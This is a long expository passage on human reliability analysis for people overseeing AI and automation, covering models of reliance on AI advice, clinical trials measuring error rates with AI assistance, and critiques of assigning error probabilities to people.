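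The numbers are harder to interpret. Jafarli and Al-Douri took their base probabilities and multipliers from earlier work by Levine. The base probability of operating the control column incorrectly is .00029, and high stress and degraded attention raise it to .0008. Swain and Guttmann's rule for extremely high stress would give .25, about 300 times as much. The lower figure may be more accurate, because holding a control column is simpler than most reactor tasks, but one flight isn't enough evidence to tell.

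The analysis is also retrospective. Jafarli and Al-Douri built the model from accident reports that described what the crew got right and wrong. Its lowest error probabilities were for holding the column and cutting the power, which they found reasonable because the crew had managed both. Since the reports already contained that information, the agreement is weak evidence that the model could have predicted what the crew would do. Skogstad and colleagues point out that AI is much easier to include in any retrospective analysis, because the analyst already knows how every system behaved.

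MCAS was also conventional automation that followed a fixed rule, not an AI in the sense that matters here. The pilots' training on the new aircraft model hadn't covered it. Jafarli and Al-Douri present their work as relevant to collaboration between people and AI, but leave the failure modes of AI systems, and their probabilities, for future research. Without those, analysts can use Phoenix to describe how a crew responds to a machine's error, but can't estimate how often the crew and the machine will fail together.

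### The driver and the car as a team

Researchers have done more of this work on cars, especially at Level 3 automation, where the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver must take over on request. Liao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) combined four techniques to study these takeovers in *A human reliability analysis method based on STPA-IDAC and BN-SLIM*. They first used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for control actions that would be unsafe in a given situation. Some critics would use STPA in place of error probabilities. The researchers then used IDAC to classify each unsafe action as a failure of information, decision or action, and linked it to performance shaping factors (PSFs).

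For the calculation they joined a Bayesian network to an older technique, the Success Likelihood Index Method (SLIM). In its basic form, experts weight each PSF by importance and rate how favourable it is in the situation. The analyst multiplies the weights by the ratings, adds the results to get an index, and converts the index to a probability:

log(HEP) = a × index + b

Two tasks with known error rates fix the constants a and b. If a task with an index of .9 has an HEP of .001 and one with an index of .1 has an HEP of .1, a task with an index of .5 has an HEP of .01. For a new kind of work, it is hard to find two tasks with known error rates.

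Liao and colleagues replaced fixed ratings with probabilities drawn from expert opinion and empirical data. The analysts used their own reasoning to decide which unsafe actions to include in the model and which PSFs lead to them. They then ran the network backwards, from a failed takeover to its likely causes, and ranked the PSFs by how much their probabilities shifted. A carmaker could use that ranking to decide what to improve first. However, the ranking is only as good as the expert opinion behind the probabilities, and a regulator couldn't use it to predict how many takeovers will fail.

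A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) goes further and includes the car's own performance. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations*, treat driver and car as two members of a team, and describe both with one list of PSFs. Ali Mosleh, who helped to develop IDAC and Phoenix, is among them. Some of the translations are close and others are loose:

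| Factor | In the driver | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Division of attention between the task and the surroundings | Division of computing resources between sensing, planning and control |
| Experience | Driving experience, with and without automation | Range of data and testing behind the software |
| Bias | Expectations that lead the driver to ignore contrary information | Gaps in the training data and limits of the sensors |
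| Risk tolerance | Attitude to safety, which affects how soon the driver acts | Safety margins and learned driving style |
| Stress | Present | No equivalent |

The two columns use the same words for very different things. Data on drivers' eye movements, for example, can't help estimate how a car's computer allocates its memory. Correa-Jullian and colleagues acknowledge that many of the car's factors depend on design decisions and will be hard to quantify.

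Their team factors are more promising, because they describe problems that neither member has alone. One is *role awareness*, each member's grasp of its own duties. For example, a driver may believe that the car will handle roadworks, when the car's designers assumed that the driver would watch for them. The group also draws on a version of IDAC that covers how team members detect, point out and correct each other's errors. In this model, a silent failure is an error that the car neither detects nor points out, which leaves the driver to recover from it alone.

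A UCLA dissertation, *Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving Systems*, extends the approach to drivers who use simpler assistance features and to remote operators who supervise fleets. Its causal model of the driver and car has also been tested. In UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, 72 people drove a simulated Level 3 car in light or heavy traffic, with or without a warning that they needed to take over. Those who got a timely warning had a 6% chance of a collision, compared with up to 52% for those who got none. Heavy traffic also raised drivers' workload and often outweighed the benefit of a warning.

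The results support some of the arrows in the model, such as the one from warnings to safer takeovers. They provide little evidence about the rest, because the experiment varied only two of the 22 factors listed in the 2024 paper. The group has yet to predict collisions from a driver's profile and the situation, or to use its findings on how drivers' trust changes over repeated takeovers.

### Simulating a job as it changes

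A Bayesian network usually describes a single moment. If reliance drifts over months, an analyst needs a model of change over time, and Skogstad and colleagues suggest that the introduction of AI may be a good opportunity to adopt *dynamic* methods. These simulate the machine and a virtual operator step by step. At each step the operator takes in information, decides and acts, which changes conditions such as workload. The analyst runs the simulation thousands of times and counts the failures. IDAC can run this way, and researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and elsewhere have built similar simulations of reactor staff.

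Suppose a supervisor starts with a .9 chance of checking each output from an AI. Each output without a discovered mistake multiplies the chance of checking the next one by .99, and discovering a mistake restores it to .9. After 100 outputs without a discovered mistake, the chance of a check has fallen to .33, and after 300 it's about .04. The rarer the AI's mistakes, the less likely the supervisor is to catch the next one. A missed mistake doesn't restore the chance of checking, so the decline continues. Skogstad and colleagues worry about this decline, which a model with a fixed .10 chance of missing an error can't reproduce.

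The example also shows how much such a model depends on its assumptions. Changing .99 to .999 raises the chance of a check after 300 uneventful outputs from .04 to .67. Researchers need to find out which value is closer for real supervisors, and whether their checking declines this way at all.

### The cost of more detail

The main objection to more detailed models is that they need more numbers. If an effect has n direct causes, each either present or absent, its table needs 2ⁿ probabilities, so ten causes need 1,024. Developers keep the tables small by adding intermediate steps. If five causes feed one mechanism, five feed another and the two mechanisms produce the error, the total is 32 + 32 + 4, or 68. This assumes that the two groups of causes affect the error only through those mechanisms. Even 68 probabilities are a lot to measure, and experts estimate those that the data don't cover.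 A network that relies on many such estimates may be no more accurate than a SPAR-H worksheet, though its detail makes it look more scientific.

Experience with new reactors suggests that analysts leave out detail when they lack data. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, searched for human reliability studies of very small reactors from 2020 to 2025 and found eight that quantified human error. Only one used a formal method, SPAR-H, and its analysts applied the base probabilities without adjusting them for conditions.

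Defenders of the new models can reply that the older methods need the same information but don't show when it is missing. SPAR-H uses a single multiplier for a misleading interface to cover how persuasive the advice is, how busy the doctor is and how often the AI has been right before. A network at least shows which of these factors someone has measured. It also divides a large question into smaller ones that experiments can answer.

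Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, filled in a network in this way. They simulated a small driverless ferry that crosses a canal in Trondheim, Norway. The ferry could avoid one approaching boat by itself, but when there were two, a remote operator had to take over. The 32 participants, half of them professional navigators and half video gamers, had either 20 or 60 seconds to act, supervised either one ferry or three, and did or did not get a warning. The share who took over too late gives the table for one part of the network:

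| Time available | Ferries supervised | Warning | Share too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One | Yes | 0 |
| 20 seconds | One | No | .25 |
| 20 seconds | Three | Yes | .25 |
| 20 seconds | Three | No | 1 |
| 60 seconds | One or three | Yes or no | 0 |

No expert had to guess these values, which show an interaction that a worksheet would leave out. With 20 seconds available, losing the warning or supervising more ferries raised the share of late takeovers to a quarter, and the two together raised it to 100%. With 60 seconds, neither made any difference. SPAR-H's multipliers would have raised the error rate by the same factor whatever the time available.

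However, these values are very rough. Shares of .25 would fit a row that represents four attempts. If a row does represent four attempts, seeing no failures is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference between navigators and gamers, so they left experience out of the network. But with 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

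The network's overall predictions also depend on how often each kind of emergency happens on real ferries, which the experiment couldn't measure. For an operator with three ferries, Cheng and colleagues calculate a .31 chance of taking over too late. This is the average of .25, 1, 0 and 0, and it assumes that half of all emergencies leave only 20 seconds and that half come without a warning, as in the experiment. If only one emergency in ten left so little time, the same table would give about .06.

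Radziszewski and Sakurahara estimated how much uncertainty such gaps create. They invented a dataset of 21 entries with gaps like those in the NRC's data for IDHEAS, then used a simplified version of the method to estimate error probabilities from it. They measured the uncertainty as the ratio of a high estimate (the 95th percentile) to a low one (the 5th). In three test cases the ratio was between 1.9 and 3.6, no worse than for many other inputs to a reactor risk assessment. They found that it could rise to between 5 and 10 when a condition had fewer than three entries.

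These figures probably understate the uncertainty in work with AI. Radziszewski and Sakurahara assumed in advance that no weight could exceed 5. Because of that limit, even with no data, a weight equally likely to lie anywhere from 1 to 5 has a high estimate only 4 times its low one. SPAR-H multiplies the probability of error by 50 for a misleading interface. If bad advice from an AI can raise errors by anything like that much, the real uncertainty is far larger.

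Their method is still useful for showing where new data would help most. In the most uncertain of the three cases, nearly all the uncertainty came from a single weight with no entries. A hospital that built a network for its AI alerts could use the same calculation to find the number that adds the most uncertainty, and then run a trial to measure that number.

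## The case for measuring error rates directly

Many clinical and human-factors researchers would run the trial and leave out the network. They think nobody can predict how well a person will perform with an AI from tables, or from how well each performs alone, so researchers have to watch the two together and count the mistakes. Sánchez (2026) argues for this in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, and describes a trial that supports it. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, so a prediction based on the model's ability would have been far too high.

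*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar gap across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It combined results from different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = .64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −.23). The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI (g = .46), and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −.54).

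In one set of experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' sample, people looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with an AI, which was below the AI's own score of 73%. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with an AI that also scored 73%. The researchers suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

The same three researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, they again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = .53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI by itself. Results in both overviews varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide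 to any particular hospital. The averages also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

### What to count

Four rates describe most of what an analyst would want to know:

| Rate | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided error rate | Errors without the AI | All cases judged without the AI |
| Error rate given wrong advice | Errors when the AI is wrong | All cases in which the AI is wrong |
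| Correct-to-incorrect rate | Correct judgements that become wrong with the AI | Judgements that were correct without it |
| Incorrect-to-correct rate | Wrong judgements that become correct with the AI | Judgements that were wrong without it |

*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reports an experiment in which people answered a question, saw an AI's recommendation and answered again. It uses the last two denominators. Other studies divide by every judgement in the experiment, which can make the same harm look much smaller.

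*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a *crossover* trial of software that reads slides of lung tissue. In this kind of trial, the same people judge the same cases with and without the AI. Eight pathologists read 658 cases both ways, four weeks apart to help them forget the cases. Their accuracy rose from 83.2% without the AI to 91.7% with it. In 477 of the 5,264 pairs of readings, a diagnosis that was wrong without the AI was right with it, and the reverse happened in 32.

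The AI was wrong in only 120 of the assisted readings, and in 93 of these (78%) the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. The 78% overstates over-reliance, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 answers changed from right to wrong, which is 0.2% of all assisted readings and 10% of those with wrong advice. However, an answer could change from right to wrong only if the pathologist had been right unaided, which was the case in at most 39 of the 120 readings. The correct-to-incorrect rate for wrong advice was therefore at least 31%.

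Another difficulty with crossover trials is that people sometimes disagree with themselves when they read a case twice, so some of the 32 harmful changes may not have been caused by the AI. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for a judgement, showing the AI's advice and asking again straight away. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used this design with medical experts who estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38.

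Doctors sometimes abandon a correct diagnosis even when the AI agrees with it. In 1,300 assessments of ear images, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* counted 384 corrected errors and 46 correct diagnoses that became wrong. In 33 of the 46, the doctor's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so at most 13 could be cases of following bad advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found similar behaviour among doctors looking for early cancer in the gullet, where experts were more likely than non-experts to drop a correct diagnosis when the AI was also correct.

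Asking for a first judgement may itself change how people respond, since someone who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) avoided this by hiding an AI diagnostic assistant's suggestions from the doctor in 120 of 260 spoken consultations. Thirteen family doctors held the consultations with simulated patients, and the assistant ran in all of them.

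When doctors could see a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, their first diagnosis matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). Most of the matches would therefore have happened anyway, presumably because the same cases misled both doctor and software. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37. The experiment was too small to show that seeing the wrong suggestion made any difference, even though the AI was wrong in more than a third of consultations.

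### How many wrong outputs a study needs

The problem is much worse when errors are rare. Suppose people make no errors in n encounters with a wrong AI output. If their true error rate is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = .05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. If people make no errors on 300 wrong outputs, that shows only that their error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong outputs if nobody makes an error, or about 4,700 if there is one error.

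In the lung trial, the AI was wrong in 2.3% of assisted readings. At that rate, researchers would need about 130,000 readings, 25 times as many as the trial had, to collect 3,000 wrong outputs. They would need even more with a more accurate AI.

The encounters are also unlikely to be independent, because some people are more careful than others. Suppose 100 doctors each see 30 wrong outputs, and the correlation between one doctor's responses is .1. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 29 × .1, or 3.9. The 3,000 encounters then give only as much information as about 770 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about .004.

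Measuring a high error rate takes far fewer encounters than measuring a low one. If people accept wrong advice 30% of the time, 300 independent encounters are enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points. Direct measurement is therefore a practical way to find out that people perform badly, but it takes many more encounters to prove to a regulator that they almost never fail.

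Researchers can get more wrong outputs by planting them. In this kind of *reader study*, they collect cases with known answers, alter some of the AI's outputs and record what people do. Planted errors are usually far more common than real ones. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment in which the advice was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, and a trial in which a language model's suggestions contained serious errors in three of six cases. By comparison, in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses.

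This could bias the result in either direction. People who see many mistakes may become suspicious and catch more than they would at work, where the AI is nearly always right. But they may also take less care because no patient will suffer. These effects could cancel out, but an experimenter can't assume that they do.

As in the invented trial of the doctor's alert, a hospital could measure how often the AI is wrong by running it alone on thousands of old cases, and separately measure how often doctors accept its mistakes by planting errors. Together, the two rates predict how often the AI will make a mistake that a doctor accepts only if doctors respond to rare real mistakes as they did to the frequent planted ones.

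### Trials in routine care

The best way to find out what happens in a workplace is to run trials there, but few researchers do. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 86 compared people using AI with people working without it. Most measured short-term performance on a task. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four judged the AI by patient outcomes.

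The largest exception is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a process in which the AI sent each examination to one radiologist or two and helped them to look for cancer. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results with their colleagues. The detection rates in this table come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises:

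| Outcome | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening doesn't detect but that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are the most important outcome because a process that finds more cancers at screening could still miss dangerous ones. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI met their criterion. It also cut the number of readings by 44%.

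This is strong evidence that the whole process works at least as well as double reading. Screening missed about 19.5% of cancers with AI and 26.2% without, which is close to a human error probability for the process. Those figures overstate the radiologists' errors, because some interval cancers are invisible or not yet present at screening.

The trial can't show how often radiologists err when they receive wrong advice. The rates above correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI may have prevented 11 misses and caused none, or it may have prevented 31 and caused 20 by reassuring radiologists who would otherwise have looked harder. The totals would be the same, but a hospital that knew about the 20 would have good reason to change how the AI presents its results. Even with more than 100,000 women, the trial couldn't rule out an 18% increase in interval cancers.

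Patient outcomes can be an even less sensitive measure. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), by staff of OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, compared 39,849 patient visits with and without an AI that warned clinicians of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. A randomised trial then followed more than 9,600 patients at 16 Penda clinics. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, clinicians again made better decisions, but patients' short-term outcomes didn't change significantly. The medical news outlet ReachMD reports a 14-day treatment failure rate of 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without. A trial that counts only treatment failures can miss a real change in clinicians' error rates, because many patients recover after a poor decision and some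 deteriorate after a good one.

### What hospital records can measure

Hospital records cover far more ordinary work than most trials. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines an AI that flags pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the lungs. The study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at an American hospital system, before and after it introduced the AI between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year but only 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Some radiologists rejected half the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

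These are rates of disagreement, and the researchers would have needed an independent check of which scans really showed a clot to turn them into error rates. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned to trust a reliable AI, or that they came to rely on it too much. If 20% of the flags were false, radiologists who rejected 30% must have dismissed at least 10 real clots per 100 flags, and those who rejected 12% must have accepted at least 8 false flags per 100. If only 10% were false, the later radiologists may have made as few as 2 errors per 100 flags.

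Follow-up scans help only a little. About 26 of the patients whose flag a radiologist had rejected had another scan within 30 days, and in about eight of them both the radiologist and the AI then found a clot. Some of the clots may have formed after the first scan, and patients who come back for another scan are unlikely to be typical. Death rates hardly changed after the hospitals introduced the AI, which is reassuring, but deaths from a modest rise in missed clots could easily have gone unnoticed among deaths from other causes.

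### The next version and the next hospital

An accurate measurement can also go out of date. MASAI finished recruiting in December 2022, and its final results appeared in January 2026. By then, a new version of the AI had been available to clinics since December 2024. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran the trial's version and the new one on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The share of screen-detected cancers with the highest risk score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Among women whom radiologists had recalled for further tests but who had no cancer, the share with the highest score also rose, from 25.2% to 31.4%.

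The new version was more accurate overall, but it made different mistakes. Of 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to the highest score and 24 moved down from it. A radiologist who had learned where the old version was weak would have to learn the new version's weaknesses. Larsen and colleagues compared only the software's scores and did not test whether radiologists would catch the new version's mistakes as often as the old one's.

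Moving an AI to another hospital causes similar problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers installed Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the data differed enough from their archive to require new thresholds. Sánchez describes a worse case, in which hundreds of American hospitals used a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. In a test on 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians hadn't recognised how poorly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

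Supporters of direct measurement can reply that hospitals should repeat the measurement after each update, by showing doctors a few hundred planted errors and comparing the results with the previous round. Three hundred planted errors would easily reveal a jump from 10% to 30% in the share of wrong advice that doctors accept. But they would be too few to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, because the expected number of accepted errors would only go from 0.3 to 0.9.

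## The case against error probabilities for people

Analysts who predict or count errors assume that a person doing a job has an error rate. Some of the best-known writers on industrial safety doubt this. They think people's mistakes depend so heavily on how others have designed the work that giving the person an error rate is misleading, and that the effort would be better spent on the design.

### The tasks that automation leaves over

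A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operators whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) calls what is left an arbitrary collection of tasks. Bainbridge was writing about process plants and aircraft, where people still had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

Someone who used to run a plant by hand loses fine control after long periods of monitoring an automated one, and so may take over as a beginner. Something is usually wrong with the plant by then, so the job needs more skill than normal. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone who has to act in seconds doesn't have the time.

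Watching is no easier. Bainbridge wrote, citing experiments on vigilance, that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The half-hour limit applies more to a driver in a self-steering car than to a radiologist, who has something to examine in every scan.

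Another of Bainbridge's objections applies directly to AI. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to reject. Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task". It may be easier when the person and the machine make different mistakes, since the person can then catch some of the machine's errors even if the machine makes better decisions overall.

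Bainbridge proposed changes to the work. Operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, and should shut themselves down where that is cheap and simple. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

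### Error as a judgement after the event

Dekker, in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, argues that human error is a judgement people make in hindsight about actions that made sense to the workers at the time. Suppose a doctor sensibly dismisses the fortieth false alert of the day, then dismisses the forty-first because it looks the same. If that patient is bleeding, an investigator will call the second dismissal an error. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, adds a reason to distrust accident statistics. People depart from written procedures every day, usually without harm, so after an accident an investigator can nearly always find a broken rule to blame.

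This is a serious problem for error rates based on accident reports, and a smaller one for trials. When researchers plant a wrong AI output in a case with a known answer, they decide what counts as an error before any doctor sees the case. The resulting rate still doesn't show that the doctors were careless. If most alerts are false, a doctor who dismisses them quickly may be using their time well and will still miss some real ones.

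Erik Hollnagel, who created the CREAM method, came to doubt the whole practice of assigning error probabilities to people. In *Human Reliability Assessment in Context* (2005), he argues that analysts copied the structure of plant risk assessments, although human work can't be split into parts as a machine can. He thinks failures depend on the context, so he wants analysts to study how the context varies instead of looking for an HEP. The driverless ferry experiment gives this some support, because the share of late takeovers depended heavily on the conditions. But the experiment also shows that researchers can measure error rates within a context.

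Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker also argue that variation in how people work is useful. Their paper *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024) distinguishes *work-as-imagined*, the job as managers and designers picture it, from *work-as-done*. It describes an operating theatre that got new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung machines. Before each operation, the staff had to plug in cables, label and zero the sensors, and arrange the readings on a fixed display so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call this display the "normal" screen, although the equipment never showed it without this work. An analyst who counted every departure from the designers' plan as an error would have counted the steps that made the equipment usable.

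Reliability analysts know about this gap. Swain and Guttmann found it when they watched the inspector ask the assembler for the correct torque. They responded by adjusting the probability. Hollnagel and Dekker would instead ask the staff what gets in their way.

### Accidents in which every part works

In one US Air Force system, an operator had to open a relief valve to prevent a build-up of pressure, and a second valve if the first one failed. One day the operator gave the command to open the first valve, and the lights showed that it was open. But the lights were wired to show only that the valve had power, and it had not opened. The operator left the second valve closed, and the system exploded.

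Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses this case to criticise probabilistic risk assessment. The analysts had correctly estimated that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but their model left out the wiring because nobody had a probability for a design error. If they had noticed the error, they should have fixed it instead of assigning it a probability. The operator's mistake was a reasonable response to a false display.

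In Leveson's view, accidents happen when a whole system, including its managers and regulators, fails to keep its behaviour within safe limits, which can happen even when no part is broken. Risk models based on chains of failures also tend to treat those failures as independent when they have a common cause, such as a cut in the maintenance budget. Leveson gives the example of American railways, where 16,000 workers died while coupling cars between 1888 and 1894. Managers blamed carelessness, but a more accurate estimate of how often workers slipped would not have prevented any deaths by itself. Congress required automatic couplers in 1893, and by 1896 the death rate had fallen by 35%.

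The critics disagree among themselves. Hollnagel distinguishes traditional "Safety-I", which focuses on what goes wrong, from "Safety-II", which focuses on how people make things go right. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replies that Safety-I bears little resemblance to anything safety engineers have done in at least 70 years.

### An alert system in STPA

Leveson's alternative is Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Liao and colleagues combined with a Bayesian network in their study of takeovers. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied STPA to clinical alerts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Those alerts follow rules that people wrote, but the same steps work for an AI. The example here is again the doctor whose software warns that a patient may be bleeding internally.

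The analyst starts with *losses*, the outcomes the hospital wants to avoid, such as a patient's death. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that a bleeding patient goes untreated, and another is that a patient who isn't bleeding gets a dangerous treatment. The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint on the design, such as a maximum time between the start of bleeding and treatment.

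The next step is the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. The doctor controls the patient's treatment and gets feedback from blood tests, the patient's condition and the AI. A hospital IT team controls the AI's settings and gets feedback from fault reports. Above them are the software company, which sends updates, and the managers, who set staffing levels for the ward and the IT team.

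The analyst then takes each controller's actions and asks how they could be unsafe. STPA recognises four ways:

| How the action is unsafe | Example for the doctor |
|---|---|
| Not taken | Does not order a scan when the patient is bleeding and the AI has given no alert |
| Taken | Reverses a blood thinner when the alert is false and the patient is at risk of a clot |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Orders the scan only after other alerts, when the patient is already in shock |
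| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Ends close observation when the alert clears but the bleeding continues |

The VA project also examines people other than the doctor. In one example from *STPA Applied to Health Information Systems* (2025), a presentation of the project, the IT team fails to create an alert for patients who have been on a drug for some time without a recommended lab test.

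Finally, the analyst writes *loss scenarios* to explain how each unsafe action could happen. For the scan that the doctor doesn't order, one scenario is that the AI usually catches bleeds, so the doctor takes the lack of a warning as a sign that there is no bleed. In another, the laboratory has changed its codes and the AI no longer receives blood results, but the screen looks the same as when the AI has found nothing wrong. Other scenarios cover correct decisions that fail in practice, such as when the doctor orders a scan but the order never reaches the scanning department, or the patient is treated but keeps bleeding.

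These scenarios lead directly to design changes. The screen could show when the AI last received a blood result, and the laboratory could be required to tell the IT team before it changes a code. At the VA, Thomas and colleagues found that three or four people managed thousands of alert rules. Nobody was responsible for checking whether a rule still worked, and some rules were several versions behind the supplier's. The IT team learned of faults mainly when staff chose to report them, and said it had received no findings from investigations of harm to patients. The report recommends giving every rule an owner, monitoring rules actively and hiring enough people to do it.

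A SPAR-H worksheet about the doctor would have left out nearly all of this. But STPA gives no probabilities. A hospital that follows it learns that a doctor may mistake missing data for good news, but not how often this will happen.

The results also depend on the analyst. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, warns that engineers with little training in human factors may miss important scenarios, and provides prompts to help them. But the method seems to suit AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied it to three kinds of machine learning, including a generative model, and found that its main steps needed few changes.

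Hollnagel's alternative is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). The analyst lists the functions that make up everyday work, such as taking blood or reviewing alerts, and records how each depends on the others and how its timing and quality normally vary. The analyst then looks for ordinary variations that are dangerous only in combination. For example, blood results may come late on a busy morning when doctors start their rounds early, but this matters only if the nurse who usually phones with urgent results is away. FRAM is good at describing how this ward copes with such variation, but like STPA it gives no probability in its basic form.

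### Failures that nobody has listed

Analysts can give a human error probability (HEP) only for a defined task, but someone who oversees an AI has to deal with whatever the AI gets wrong. The designers can't list those failures beforehand, and they would correct many of them if they could. Bainbridge similarly argued that instructors can teach only general strategies for handling unknown faults, because those faults can't be simulated, and that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation.

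The mix of failures also changes as engineers improve the machine. *Considering human/machine interactions* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf) discusses safety drivers, who sit in self-driving cars during road tests and intervene when something goes wrong. The drivers report the dangerous behaviour they notice and engineers correct it, so the dangerous behaviour that remains is increasingly the kind drivers are bad at noticing.

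In an invented example, a driver misses 5% of a car's obvious mistakes and 70% of its subtle ones. Engineers then correct 80 of the 90 obvious mistakes that the car makes over a given distance:

| | Before the corrections | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistakes | 90 | 10 |
| Subtle mistakes | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes the driver misses | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| Driver's HEP | .115 | .375 |

The driver's HEP has more than tripled, although the driver is as good as before and the car is safer. An analyst who kept using .115 for the new version would expect the driver to miss 2.3 of the 20 remaining mistakes, less than a third of the number the driver actually misses.

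This argument is strong against a *fixed* HEP for an overseer, but weaker against measuring one for each version of the software. Its strength also depends on the job. A radiologist's task is to find tumours, whatever made the software miss them, so researchers can collect missed tumours without knowing the causes and count how many the radiologist finds. It is much harder to collect a fair sample of everything that might confuse a self-driving car, so the argument applies better to safety drivers and remote operators.

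### What reliability analysts reply

A hospital may be able to afford only one improvement to its alerts, either hiring someone to maintain them or buying software that hides the AI's assessment until the doctor has recorded their own. An analyst can use STPA to justify both, but not to determine which would prevent more harm. Leveson's advice to fix a flaw instead of measuring it works for a badly wired light, which an engineer can correct permanently, but nobody can correct a doctor's trust in software that way. Some risk will remain whichever option the hospital chooses.

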